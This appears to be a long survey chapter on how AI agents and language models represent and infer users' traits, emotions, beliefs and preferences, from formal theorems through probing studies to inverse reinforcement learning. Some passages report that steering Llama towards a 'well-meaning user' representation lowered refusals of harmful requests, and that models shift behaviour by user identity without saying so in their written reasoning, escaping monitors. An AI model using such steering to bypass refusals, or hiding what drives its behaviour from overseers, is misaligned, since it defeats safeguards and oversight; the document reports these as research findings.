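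The theorem also depends on stating goals in terms of the true state of the environment. If the goals concern only what the agent can observe, an optimal agent may not need to know the underlying probabilities. This matters a great deal with people, whose moods and beliefs are hidden. For example, a developer can't observe a customer's worry directly and can far more easily measure whether the customer clicks "satisfied". An agent may be excellent at getting customers to click it without having learned what relieves their worry.

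*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) starts from observations instead, and requires the agent to perform well only on average. The tests are bets on what the agent will observe after a given series of actions. Suppose two customers both write "I'll pay soon", but one has broken that promise twice. The reliable customer has an 80 per cent chance of paying, and the other has a 20 per cent chance. An agent that remembers only the latest message can't tell them apart, so on average it bets correctly half the time, whereas an agent that remembers the broken promises is right 80 per cent of the time. To do well on such bets, an agent must therefore remember whatever distinguishes the two customers.

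Nayebi stresses that no theorem of this type can show that an agent must distinguish two situations if its goals never test the difference.

### From an environment to people

A person's reaction to an agent's action is a change in the agent's environment. If an agent is competent at long tasks that depend on many such reactions, its policy must contain approximate probabilities of those reactions. Training the agent to do its job well would therefore produce a user model, even if its developers never built one and would prefer not to have one.

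The main difficulty is that the agent in the proof faces the same state repeatedly. This is reasonable for a machine with a worn part, but a customer who receives a twenty-fifth reminder is not in the same state as when the first one arrived. We could include the customer's whole history in the state, but then no state would ever recur. The theorem also requires a finite environment in which every state is reachable from every other, and a customer who closes an account in anger may never come back.

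Sending the reminders to 25 different customers, as in the example, avoids this problem because each new customer counts as a return to the state "customer with an overdue bill". But the theorem then guarantees only a model of the average customer, and only while the mix of customers stays the same. The theorem requires that probabilities don't change over time, but people learn. If word gets round that the firm never acts before its third reminder, fewer people will pay after the first, so the agent's own behaviour will have changed the probabilities.

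None of this shows that an agent could manage people without a model of them. Richens and colleagues expect more realistic environments to demand more of an agent, because it would have to keep learning as it worked. They did not prove this, but it is plausible, since an agent would find it harder to reach its goals in a changing environment without information about how that environment was changing.

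Competence is also uneven. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that if an agent is less than optimal and chooses each action from the current state and goal alone, no limit below 1 on its failure rate can hold at every depth. They therefore examine one reaction at a time, and show that an agent that performs well on goals that isolate a reaction must have an accurate estimate of that reaction. Elsewhere the agent's model can be completely wrong. For example, success at an online task may depend on one step, such as submitting an order form, and mistakes about everything else may never affect it.

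This gap is serious for the people an agent affects. The bill-chasing agent has to learn how customers respond to reminders, because its success depends on their responses, but it does not need to learn what happens to a customer's children when the money goes toward the bill. The check that Lu and colleagues propose would not make such gaps easy for an outside evaluator to find, because their algorithm requires the true probability as an input. The evaluator would already have to know how often people panic to certify that an agent predicts it correctly.

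Even a perfect model of people's reactions predicts only their behaviour. Two customers might both pay after a stern reminder, one to be free of the debt and the other out of fear, skipping meals to do it. If their responses are the same in every way that affects the agent's goals, the agent need not distinguish them. A developer could give the agent the goal of leaving customers better off, but would first have to decide which states count as better.

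Nayebi identifies a further limit, which concerns what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Suppose half of customers pay if they get a reminder and half pay if they don't. The reminder may make no difference to anyone, or it may prompt half of them to pay and annoy the other half, who would have paid without it, into refusing. An agent can know both probabilities exactly without knowing which of these is true, so it can't determine whether it helped or harmed any particular customer.

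### When it pays to attribute beliefs to others

In the theorems above, people are part of the environment. They react with certain probabilities but do not try to predict the agent. When both sides try to predict each other, a theory of mind may help. This is the ability to attribute beliefs and intentions to others and predict their behaviour from these. Lenaerts, Saponara and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of a theory of mind*, used a computer model to study when strategies with this ability outcompete those without it. They summarise the work in *ToM4AI 2026*, a workshop volume edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026).

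In the model, two players play a version of the centipede game. On each turn, one player either takes the larger share of a pot, which ends the game, or passes, which doubles the pot and gives the other player a turn. Both gain if the pot grows, but each would like to be the one who takes the larger share. If the taker gets 80 per cent, taking 80 from a pot of 100 is better than passing and getting 40 when the other player takes from a pot of 200. Perfectly rational players who reason backwards from the end would therefore take at the first step. In experiments, people usually wait longer.

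Each strategy has two numbers, t and k. A player with k = 0 takes at step t. A player with k = 1 assumes the other player will take at step t, so it takes one step earlier. A player with t = 5 and k = 2 assumes the other player is reasoning in this way and will take at step 4, so it takes at step 3. Each stage of reasoning has some chance of an error, which moves the answer one step up or down. Strategies that earn more tend to spread through the population.

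Strategies that attribute beliefs prevailed over a wide range of settings, as long as reasoning was imperfect and players faced uncertain but higher gains later in the game. In the settings that best matched the human experiments, the most common level of reasoning was k = 2 and levels above 3 were the rarest, even though the model included no penalty for extra reasoning. The result depends on the model's details. In a different evolutionary model, which D. O. Stahl studied in 1993, players who simply took the right action did as well as those who reasoned their way to it.

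The model includes belief-attributing strategies from the start, so it shows when selection favours them but not how a neural network might acquire one in training. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, likewise designed their agent to infer what others are like. It cooperates with those it judges to be like itself, and cooperation emerged in their simulations.

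The successful players in the centipede game were also systematically wrong about each other. They first believed that the other player would wait longer than players really did, and further reasoning then led them to move earlier, at a sensible step. Saponara, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution favours positively biased reasoning in sequential interactions with high future gains*, found that a form of reasoning close to wishful thinking came to dominate under the conditions that best matched the human data. This is consistent with the result of Richens and colleagues, because their agents must succeed at many different goals, and an error that is harmless for one goal is likely to show up in another. In a single game, one mistake can cancel out another indefinitely. An agent that performs well at one narrow task with people may therefore be wrong about what those people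 believe, and its success at the task would not reveal the error.

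## What do today's language models represent about the person they are talking to?

Researchers can investigate what a language model represents about a person by examining the numbers it computes as it processes a conversation, and by changing those numbers to see whether the reply changes, so they don't have to rely on the model's success at a task.

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a man who asked a chatbot for outfit advice without mentioning his gender. A display connected to the model's internal activity showed "female", and the chatbot kept suggesting dresses. Whether an observer can decode an attribute of the user from the model's activity, whether the model acts on that attribute, and whether it is correct are separate questions. Here it seems that the user's supposed gender could be decoded and that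 the model acted on it, but it was wrong.

### How probes and steering work

Every layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, called an activation, for each word or part of a word. In Llama-2-Chat 13B, the open model from Meta that Chen and colleagues studied, each list has 5,120 numbers. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on these lists. To build one that detects older adults, for example, they collect conversations with users of known age and find a weight for each number so that the weighted sum s is high for older adults and low for everyone else. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)) then turns the sum into a probability that the user is an older adult.

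Suppose an activation had only two numbers, 2 and 1, and the probe's weights were 1.5 and −1. The weighted sum would be 3 − 1 = 2, which gives a probability of 0.88 that the user is an older adult.

An accurate probe shows that the activations carry information about age, but the model may never use it. Researchers test whether it does by steering, which means adding a vector to the activations, often a multiple of the probe's weights, while leaving the conversation unchanged. In the example, subtracting the weights once changes the activation to 0.5 and 2, and the probability falls to 0.22. If the model now gives advice suited to a teenager, its later layers must respond to changes in that direction.

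Neither method shows whether the model is right about the user. For that, somebody has to ask the user.

### The dashboard study

To get conversations with labelled users, Chen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat write nearly 14,000, each with an imaginary user of a given age group, gender, level of education or socioeconomic status. At the end of each conversation they added a sentence such as "I think the age of this user is" and trained "reading" probes on the activation at its last word. They also trained "control" probes on the activation at the end of the user's last message.

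The steering test used 30 questions per attribute, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. The model answered each question twice, steered towards a different group each time, and GPT-4 had to match each answer to its group. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Attribute | Reading probe, accuracy | Reading probe, steering success | Control probe, accuracy | Control probe, steering success |
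|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 90% | 96% | 100% |
| Gender | 94% | 80% | 91% | 93% |
| Education | 96% | 87% | 93% | 100% |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 93% | 95% | 97% |

The control probes were slightly worse at reading every attribute but better at steering, so a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to how much the model uses what the probe detects. Some effects of steering were hard to predict. The model's first answer to a question about travel to Hawaii suggested both direct and connecting flights. When it was steered towards representing the user as having low socioeconomic status, it answered that there were no direct flights.

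Chen and colleagues then built a dashboard that showed the four estimates beside the chat and let users change them. Nineteen people used it to plan an outfit, a trip and an exercise routine. Eight were surprised that the chatbot had a model of them or that the model was so accurate, five said seeing it was uncomfortable, and seven worried about privacy. Participants still rated their wish to see the estimates at 6.1 out of 7 on average. Several women found that the chatbot gave longer or more detailed answers when they set their gender to male.

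After six exchanges, the dashboard was right about participants' age, gender and education 78 per cent of the time on average. A dashboard that always showed "adult, college-educated, female" would have been right at least 82 per cent of the time, because all 19 participants had degrees, at least 17 were adults under 65, and 11 were women. The study is therefore weak evidence that the model can work out these traits. It is better evidence that the model uses its estimates, because when the dashboard was wrong about a participant, the chatbot's answers repeatedly fitted the wrong estimate.

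### What the words alone give away

The probes may be accurate simply because they detect what a conversation is about. A model's only information about a stranger comes from the conversation, and its activations also carry information about the words themselves. If an imaginary older user mentions grandchildren and retirement, a probe may succeed by detecting those topics, whether or not the model has inferred the user's age.

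Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested this with a classifier that counted short sequences in the text and had no access to the model. It identified the four attributes with 92 to 98 per cent accuracy. The reading probes scored 94 to 98 per cent, each within the margin of error of the corresponding text classifier.

Garg proposes judging a probe by how much of the available room above such a baseline it covers:

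(probe's score − baseline) / (best possible score − baseline).

If a classifier using the words alone is 95 per cent accurate and a probe is 97 per cent accurate, the probe has gained two of the five remaining points, or 40 per cent of the possible improvement, and a small error in the baseline could account for all of that gain. Other well-known probes pass this test easily. Researchers trained some of them to tell true statements from false ones using comparisons of numbers, then tested them on Spanish–English translations. After that change of subject, a text classifier is 49 per cent accurate, no better than chance, while the probes reach 97 per cent, which is 94 per cent of the possible improvement.

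This does not show that Llama-2-Chat has no user model. The conversations were written to reveal the attribute, so a probe would score highly whether the model had inferred the user's age or only kept track of the vocabulary. Chen and colleagues' probes became more accurate in deeper layers, which suggests more than a copy of the raw text, but those layers may only have gathered more of the revealing words at the position the probe read. A harder test would use conversations from a different source than the training data. When Garg trained the text classifier on conversations by GPT-3.5 and tested it on those by Llama-2-Chat, its accuracy fell to between 76 and 90 per cent, which leaves more room for a probe to do better.

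The same doubt applies to a small experiment on how quickly a model detects a new user. The experimenter trained age probes for Llama-3.2 3B on conversations from the dashboard study, then wrote new conversations in which, for example, a child's mother takes over the keyboard. The probe's estimate changed almost at once when the new user announced the change, but took up to two exchanges on average when they didn't. The probe may only have been following the subject matter, since one line about dinosaurs and candy was enough for it to classify the user as a child. When the experimenter asked the model directly for the user's age group, it usually answered "child", whoever the user was.

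Steering largely avoids Garg's objection, because the prompt stays the same while the answer changes. But Chen and colleagues changed ten layers at every step of the reply, using a strength they had chosen because it worked on trial questions, and ordinary conversation may never move the activations that far. A vector learned from conversations with imaginary women may also encode "clothes and make-up" along with "this user is a woman", and either could lead the model to suggest dresses. The steering results show that the model can act on something closely tied to these attributes, but not how often it does so without steering.

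### Using the model's own answers as the target

In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) avoid imaginary users by measuring what the model takes the user to be, whether or not it is right. They used about 58,000 texts, of which 27,000 were real conversations with chatbots and the rest were prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. For each text, they asked the model multiple-choice questions about 13 attributes of the user. Five were social, such as gender, continent and income. The others included emotional state, trust in AI and whether the user's intent was benign or adversarial. Because models tend to favour certain answer positions, they reworded the questions, rotated the options and averaged the resulting probabilities. They call that average the model's belief.

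The next step uses two copies of the same model. The first reads the conversation but gets no question. The second gets a question, such as the one about income, but never sees the conversation. A trained matrix A compresses an activation h from the first copy, which has 4,096 numbers, into a "user vector" of 128. A second matrix, B, expands the vector again and adds it to the second copy's activation g:

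v = Ah, and then g becomes g + Bv.

Training adjusts only A and B, until the second copy's answers match the beliefs as closely as possible. The second copy receives no other information about the conversation, so whatever it gets right about the user must have come through those 128 numbers. The numbers may still encode only evidence, such as a topic typical of wealthy users, from which the second copy infers the user's income.

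Holmov and colleagues applied the method to Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B. Probes on the user vector predicted the model's beliefs almost as well as probes on the full activation, scoring about 0.67 and 0.71 respectively, where 1 is perfect. The researchers also trained probes in a more traditional way, on prompts that opened with an explicit cue about the user. These probes scored at least 0.98 on similar prompts but only about 0.4 on the real conversations. A probe that works when the prompt explicitly describes the user may therefore be a poor measure of what a model infers from ordinary conversation, which is another reason to distrust the high scores from the dashboard study.

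To test steering, the researchers moved the user vector from the average for one group towards the average for another and counted how often the model's answer about the user changed to match. In Llama this happened 78 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for steering the full activation and 13 per cent for a random push of the same size. The advantage was smaller in the other two models. Steering one attribute in Llama also changed the answers about the other 12 attributes 37 per cent of the time. The attributes are therefore not separate in the user vector, and a developer who corrected a user's gender this way might also change the model's estimate of their income.

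In one experiment, Llama refused 98 per cent of a set of harmful requests. When the researchers steered it towards representing the user as well-meaning, it refused only 62 per cent of the same requests. Steering its representation of the user's gender had no more effect than steering in a random direction. Holmov and colleagues conclude that refusal depends partly on how the model represents the user. That is plausible, but the vector for intent comes largely from comparing harmful prompts with ordinary ones, so steering may have made the request seem less harmful rather than the user better-intentioned. The gender test can't separate these explanations. In all three models, the vectors for benign intent, trust in AI, tolerance of errors and a conversational style point in almost the same direction, which suggests that they capture one broad distinction between good and bad users.

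By design, the method does not check whether the model's beliefs about the user are true. It also forces the model to choose, since none of the questions offers "don't know" as an answer. The average user vector decodes as a well-meaning, apolitical man from Europe with a middle income, though the models were highly confident only that he meant well. Most individual vectors are close to that average, so much of what the method recovers may be a default that the model uses when it has to give an answer.

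### Acting on a user's identity without mentioning it

A model is sometimes told who it is talking to. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, puts a logged-in user's email address into the text the model reads. *User awareness in frontier models*, by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, used this to test whether the user's identity changes a model's behaviour on tasks where it should make no difference. The study supplied 280 identities, including 70 well-known people in AI and 70 ordinary Americans. The tasks included predicting the model's own choices in a dilemma, grading an answer and handling requests that might be harmful.

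On average, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident in its predictions about itself when the user was a well-known figure in AI. The change was much larger for a few people. When the user was Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, Claude was 5 points less confident and 7 points less likely to treat a borderline request as suspicious. When the user was the linguist Emily Bender, Claude was 14 points more likely to treat such a request as suspicious. Zhong and colleagues then compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from several companies, and confidence was lower on 22 of them when she was the user.

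In the main experiment, the models' written reasoning referred to a recognisable user in only 118 of 14,066 trials. Some older models did so often (GLM-4.6 in 64 per cent of cases), while the newest GPT and Claude models did so in under 3 per cent but still changed their behaviour. A developer who monitors only what a model writes would miss most of these cases.

Newer tools translate activations into ordinary language, so investigators don't have to decide in advance which attributes to look for. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) describes a decoder trained to answer questions about a model's activations. It accurately recovers attributes of the user and reveals when a model has used a hint without disclosing it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues train one copy of a model to describe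 an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from that description. A more accurate reconstruction means that the description captured more of the information in the activation.

Anthropic used this second method on early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case where the model replied in Russian, the idea that the user's first language was Russian appeared repeatedly in the descriptions, well before the model wrote any Russian. The model still switched to Russian when the researchers changed the user's mention of vodka to champagne. They found faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer. The model had learned to guess a user's "real" language from slight and misleading cues, and to reply in that language.

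Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions usually get the general theme right but often include false details about the text, such as naming a king it never mentions. The descriptions therefore need to be checked against other evidence. The Russian case is convincing because the training data confirmed it.

### The user's emotions

A person's feelings, unlike their age or first language, can change from one message to the next. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters who felt one of 171 emotions. To get a vector for each emotion, they averaged the model's activations for that emotion and subtracted the average across all the emotions.

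Another test used messages to which a good reply would have a different emotional tone, such as an angry complaint that calls for a calm answer. The emotions active at the end of the user's message correlated only weakly (0.11) with those active just before Claude's reply. Claude therefore seems to represent the user's feelings separately from the tone of its own response. This may not hold for all models, since an informal replication with Llama 3.3 70B found a correlation of 0.63.

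In dialogues where the two speakers' emotions varied independently, the researchers found one set of vectors for the emotions of whoever is speaking and another, almost unrelated set for those of the other speaker. The same vectors appeared when the researchers renamed the speakers "Person 1" and "Person 2", so neither set is specific to the user or to Claude. While Claude is writing, the second set represents the user's emotions.

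Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a lasting record of how each person feels. A probe trained on dialogues in which characters hid their emotions or talked about something else identified the right emotion out of 15 in 39 to 83 per cent of cases, depending on the kind of dialogue. But on ordinary documents it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of its training examples. The researchers did find that when a text refers back to somebody, the model's representation of that person's emotion becomes active again. The model may retrieve feelings from the earlier conversation when needed. If so, an auditor who searched for a continuous record of the user's mood might find nothing, even though the mood affected the replies.

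An active emotion vector also may not match what the user feels. In one test, a user reports feeling great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and asks for more. When the researchers raised the stated dose from 1,000 to a life-threatening 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector became more active, although the user was still cheerful. The vector was tracking the danger, which is more useful for a good reply than the user's mood, but a developer who read the vector as the user's emotion would be wrong.

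### Tests of theory of mind

The research on attributes and emotions mostly leaves out what the user believes about the world. Psychologists test whether people can track someone else's beliefs with false-belief stories, such as one in which somebody moves a ball from a basket to a box while its owner is away. In the early 2020s, researchers disagreed about whether language models could pass such tests. Michal Kosinski reported that they solved many of the standard stories. Tomer Ullman found that small changes, such as making a container transparent so that the character can see inside, made a model fail. This suggested that the model had learned the usual pattern of these stories and wasn't working out what the character could know.

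By 2026 models were much better but still unreliable without help. *UserHarness* (Qian, Liu and Ji, 2026) tested them on five sets of questions about false beliefs, goals, messages between characters and what one character believes about another's beliefs. Prompted directly, GPT-5.4 answered 73 per cent correctly on average and the open model GPT-OSS-120B answered 78 per cent. Errors often occurred because the model answered from what was true in the whole story, when the character had seen only part of it.

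UserHarness makes the model go through the story step by step. At each step it records what has happened, what each character could observe, what they therefore believe, and what they do. The updates follow fixed rules. For example, a character's belief about the ball changes only if they saw someone move it or heard about it. The system then rejects any answer that requires a character to know something they couldn't have known. With this help, Claude Opus reached 96 per cent and GPT-5.4 came close.

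The higher figure measures the model and the rules together. When Qian and colleagues only asked GPT-5.4 to list observations, beliefs and goals before answering, without the external record and rules, its score rose to just 78 per cent. The rules supply the principle that people act on what they have seen and heard, which is a large part of what the test is meant to measure. The result is therefore encouraging for developers who want to build an explicit model of a user's beliefs, but it doesn't show that a chatbot keeps one on its own.

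The tests also differ from a conversation. In the stories, the model gets a full account of events and a question about somebody's beliefs. A user who asks why a program keeps crashing may wrongly believe they have installed the latest version. Nobody tells the model about this mistake or asks it what the user believes, so it has to suspect the mistake from the user's description and decide to check.

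### From attributes to what the user wants

A model can know who users are and what they believe without knowing what they want from the conversation. Some benchmarks have an agent talk to a simulated user and discover preferences that the user hasn't stated. According to Qian and colleagues, benchmarks of agents that serve users generally score whether the agent completed the task, followed the rules or satisfied the preference, rather than whether it understood the user's state of mind. If a user prefers cheap hotels, an agent that always books them would get the same score as one that had noticed the user's worry about money and would book something better once an employer was paying.

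The dashboard study shows that knowing a user's attributes can reveal little about their preferences. The man whom the chatbot took for a woman would have welcomed stereotypical advice for men. A woman objected when the chatbot left hiking out of its suggestions after she had said she was a girl. Even a perfectly accurate gender probe would not have shown that he wanted his gender to affect the advice and she did not. The man also asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives, then set his socioeconomic status towards "low" on the dashboard. The chatbot cut the trip to eight days, so the attribute overrode a preference he had stated.

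## How can a machine infer what a person wants from what the person does?

People often don't say what they want, so a machine has to infer it from what they choose, correct or reject. In most methods, the designer assumes a planner, the procedure by which a person turns wants into behaviour. For each reward function the person might have, the machine calculates how likely that planner would be to produce the observed behaviour. It then uses Bayes' rule to give more weight to the reward functions that make the behaviour more likely.

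### A choice at a fork

The most common assumption about the planner is Boltzmann rationality, which means that people choose better options exponentially more often. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write the probability that a person with reward function R chooses option c as

P(c | R) = exp(β·R(c)) / Σ exp(β·R(c′)),

where the sum covers every option c′ the person could have chosen, including c. The number β measures how reliably people choose well. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they almost always pick the best option.

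Suppose a person comes to a fork, with a coffee shop to the left and a tea shop to the right, and turns left. Left is 2 units better than right if they want coffee and 2 units worse if they want tea. With β = 1, someone who wants coffee turns left with probability e²/(e² + 1), or 0.88, and someone who wants tea does so with probability 0.12. If both wants were equally likely beforehand, the left turn raises the probability that the person wants coffee from 0.5 to 0.88. With β = 0.2, the probabilities of turning left are 0.60 and 0.40, so the same turn raises the probability that the person wants coffee only to 0.60.

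Further choices add evidence. With β = 1, a second independent choice of the same kind raises the probability that the passer-by wants coffee to 0.98. With β = 0.2, it takes five such choices to reach 0.88. The result also depends on the starting probabilities. If only one passer-by in ten wants coffee, a left turn with β = 1 raises the probability to 0.45, so tea remains more likely.

The machine also needs accurate information about which options the person had. If roadworks had closed the path to the right, everybody would have turned left, so the turn would not be evidence of what the person wanted. A machine with an old map would still assign "coffee" a probability of 0.88. Jeon and colleagues note that this risk arises whenever a machine has to assume which options a person had.

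They also justify the Boltzmann formula as the one that adds the fewest assumptions when all we know about people is how far, on average, their choices fall short of the best one. This makes it a sensible default, but it isn't evidence that people behave this way.

### From single choices to whole routes

Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from observed behaviour to a reward function, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning takes a reward function and finds a policy that earns as much reward as possible. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) assumed that the behaviour was optimal and described every reward function for which that would be true. There are always many, including one that gives every situation zero reward and so makes any behaviour optimal. Ng and Russell therefore suggested picking a reward function under which the observed policy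 beats the alternatives by as much as possible. A computer can find such a function efficiently, but it may not be the person's own. Armstrong and Mindermann later extended the problem of multiple reward functions to cases where we also don't know how the person chooses actions to pursue reward.

People rarely behave optimally, so Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied the exponential rule to whole routes. They described each route a driver might take by 22 numbers, such as the miles on each type of road and the number of left turns. If f is this list of numbers and θ is a list of weights, the probability of a route is proportional to exp(θ·f). The algorithm finds the weights in four steps:

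1. Start with a guess at the weights.
2. Calculate how many miles of each type of road, and how many turns of each kind, drivers with those weights would average.
3. Compare these averages with the recorded trips. If the drivers turned left less often than predicted, lower the weight on left turns.
4. Repeat until the averages match.

Ziebart and colleagues fitted a model of route choice to GPS records from 25 taxi drivers who covered more than 100,000 miles around Pittsburgh. They then gave the model the start and end of 7,403 other trips. On average, the route it rated most likely matched 79 per cent of the distance the driver travelled. A model that always chose the fastest route matched 72 per cent, so most of the success came from assuming that drivers want the fastest route. The fitted model also gave all 25 drivers the same weights, so it described a typical taxi driver rather than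 any individual.

A rival method applied the exponential rule separately at each junction and matched 78 per cent. The two methods can disagree even when every route is equally good. For example, one road from a junction may lead straight to the destination while the other splits into two routes. Choosing at each junction then gives the first route a probability of 50 per cent and the other two 25 per cent each, whereas choosing among whole routes gives each a third. The right method depends on whether drivers plan the whole trip in advance or decide as they go.

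Once the averages match, a machine that follows the learned weights does as well as the drivers by the drivers' own standards, even if the weights are wrong. This holds as long as the drivers care only about the 22 recorded features and their reward is a weighted sum of them. That may be enough to imitate drivers on the same roads. But if the city introduced a toll, it could not use the weights to predict how much drivers would pay to save ten minutes, because none of the features is a price.

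### Comparisons, demonstrations and corrections

Jeon and colleagues show that the Boltzmann formula also covers many other kinds of behaviour, if the designer specifies what the person was choosing between. Their example is a robot crossing a room that has a rug in it.

| What the person does | Options the person is assumed to have | What the robot learns |
|---|---|---|
| Compares two paths and picks the one that avoids the rug | Those two paths | The rug is worth avoiding |
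| Demonstrates a path around the rug | Every possible path | The rug is worth avoiding and the destination is worth reaching |
| Pushes the robot away from the rug as it moves | Every possible push | The rug is worth avoiding |

The machine can learn about the person's preference for the destination from the demonstration, because the person could have gone somewhere else. It can't learn this from the comparison or the push, because all the options in both end at that destination.

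The formula requires a reward for each option, but the reward function scores paths, so it can't score a push directly. Jeon and colleagues therefore translate each possible push into the path that stays closest to the robot's original plan while passing through the point the robot was pushed to. They treat switching the robot off similarly, as a choice between the path it was about to follow and one on which it stops where it is. A neat row of shoes by the front door is also evidence of what a person wants, because somebody chose to put effort into arranging them.

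A single comparison between two options carries at most 1 bit of information, because the person can give only two answers. A demonstration can carry far more, but interpreting it requires assumptions about which options the person had, whereas a comparison specifies them exactly.

Developers of language models rely heavily on comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people see two replies to the same message and pick the better one. With two options and β set to 1, the Boltzmann formula becomes

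P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)),

where r_A and r_B are the scores of the two replies. This is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If people prefer A three times out of four, A's score is higher by ln 3, or about 1.1. Developers train a neural network to give scores that fit the recorded choices as closely as possible, so that it can also score replies nobody has compared. They then train the language model to write replies that score highly.

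A score difference of 1.1 between replies A and B could mean that everyone slightly prefers A and picks it three times out of four, or that three-quarters of people strongly prefer A and the rest strongly prefer B. In the second case, a model that always gives reply A disappoints a quarter of its users every time.

### Inferring wants and beliefs together

So far we have assumed that the person at the fork knows which shop is which. Suppose instead that one passer-by in ten has them the wrong way round. Someone who turns left may then want tea and be mistaken, so with β = 1 the probability that the person wants coffee rises only to 0.80. If half of all passers-by were mistaken, the turn would be no evidence of what the person wants.

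The person's next action can help. Suppose one passer-by in ten is mistaken, and this person reaches the coffee shop, reads the sign, and walks back to the tea shop. If we treat this as another choice worth 2 units, the probability of "tea" rises from 0.20 to 0.64, and the probability that the person was mistaken at first rises from 0.10 to 0.29. A machine that considered only wants could not represent the mistake, so it would have to treat the first turn as a random lapse.

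Cognitive scientists call this approach inverse planning, and the method behind MindZero belongs to the same family. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) proposed it as an account of how people understand each other's actions. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) added beliefs, which the model inferred jointly with desires. The model in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) also inferred what a person had been able to see, which limits what the person could have learned.

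These models require someone to write out what each new setting contains, what people there might want and what each action does. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) used a language model to do this in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*. Their system, LIRAS, starts from a written description and a series of pictures. The language model first turns the description into a formal model of the setting and its rules, then lists the goals, beliefs and costs the agent might have. Next, it converts the pictures into positions and actions, one grid square at a time. A separate program then does the Bayesian inference, using the Boltzmann formula to calculate how likely each action was.

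One test used a task from Baker and colleagues (2017), in which a student crosses a campus to choose a food truck but cannot see every truck from every spot. Ying and colleagues compared the system's answers with people's average judgements of what the student wanted and believed. The table gives the correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| System | Beliefs | Desires |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash alone | 0.01 | 0.23 |
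| Gemini writes the models and also answers the questions | 0.03 | 0.19 |
| OpenAI's o3 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| LIRAS, with Gemini writing the models | 0.80 | 0.75 |

The second row shows that writing the models was not enough, because Gemini had a formal description of the setting but still answered badly until a separate program did the inference. The comparison with o3 is less conclusive. o3 scored higher than LIRAS on three of the nine measures across all the tasks, although the paper's abstract reports that LIRAS did best in every domain. Newer models would probably do better than o3.

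LIRAS used information about rules well. In one maze, a player needed coloured keys to open doors and reach a gem, and the pictures showed the player walking up and then turning right. When each key opened only one door, people and LIRAS both inferred that the player was heading for gem B. When the instructions allowed players to reuse keys, both gave gems A and B about equal probability, while the other systems still rated B more likely. But the player was an animated figure with no real wants, so the test could measure whether LIRAS agreed with human observers but not whether those observers would have been right about a real person.

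### Learning the model from recorded behaviour

Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, trained a neural network to infer simulated pedestrians' preferences and beliefs directly from their movements. The simulated town had 24 places to visit, in six categories such as food. Every place was open, but some pedestrians believed that certain places were closed and never went there.

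The network estimates a pedestrian's preferences from ten earlier walks. It estimates their beliefs from those walks and five more recent ones, since somebody who has stopped visiting a favourite café may think it has closed. The last part of the network predicts the destination using only these two estimates and the walk so far. A researcher can therefore change an estimated belief or preference and see how the prediction changes.

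Halfway through a walk, the network picked the right destination from 24 options 36 per cent of the time. A Bayesian method with a built-in rule about how the pedestrians chose their routes scored 35 per cent. Doering and colleagues also tested combinations of false beliefs that were absent from the training data. The network scored 34 per cent at the halfway point, compared with 28 per cent for a similar network that learned from the same information but could bypass the explicit estimates when predicting the destination. In this case, making the model of the person explicit did not reduce accuracy.

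The preference estimates were much more useful than the belief estimates. When the researchers replaced a pedestrian's estimated preferences with ones typical of another category, the probability of a destination in that category rose by 15 percentage points on average. When they changed the estimated beliefs so that the pedestrian's actual destination was closed, the probability of that destination fell by only 1.5 points, or 2.4 for pedestrians the network had not seen before. It should have fallen to zero, because no simulated pedestrian walks to a place they believe is closed. Removing the belief estimate changed the network's accuracy by less than one point.

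The network also learned from labels for each pedestrian's true preferences and beliefs. No record of real people contains such labels. Doering and colleagues suggest using past destinations as a substitute for preferences, and changes of route after an announced closure as evidence of beliefs. The route changes would be much noisier evidence, and beliefs were already harder to infer than preferences in the simulation.

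### Assistance games

Once a machine has inferred what a person wants, it still has to decide what to do, and it shouldn't simply adopt the person's reward function as its own. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot that watches people in the morning and learns that they want coffee, though nobody wants the robot to want coffee for itself.

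One proposal is now known as an assistance game. A person and a machine act in the same world and receive the same reward, which depends on the situation, what both of them do, and a parameter θ that describes what the person wants. Only the person knows θ. The machine starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates these probabilities as it observes the person's actions.

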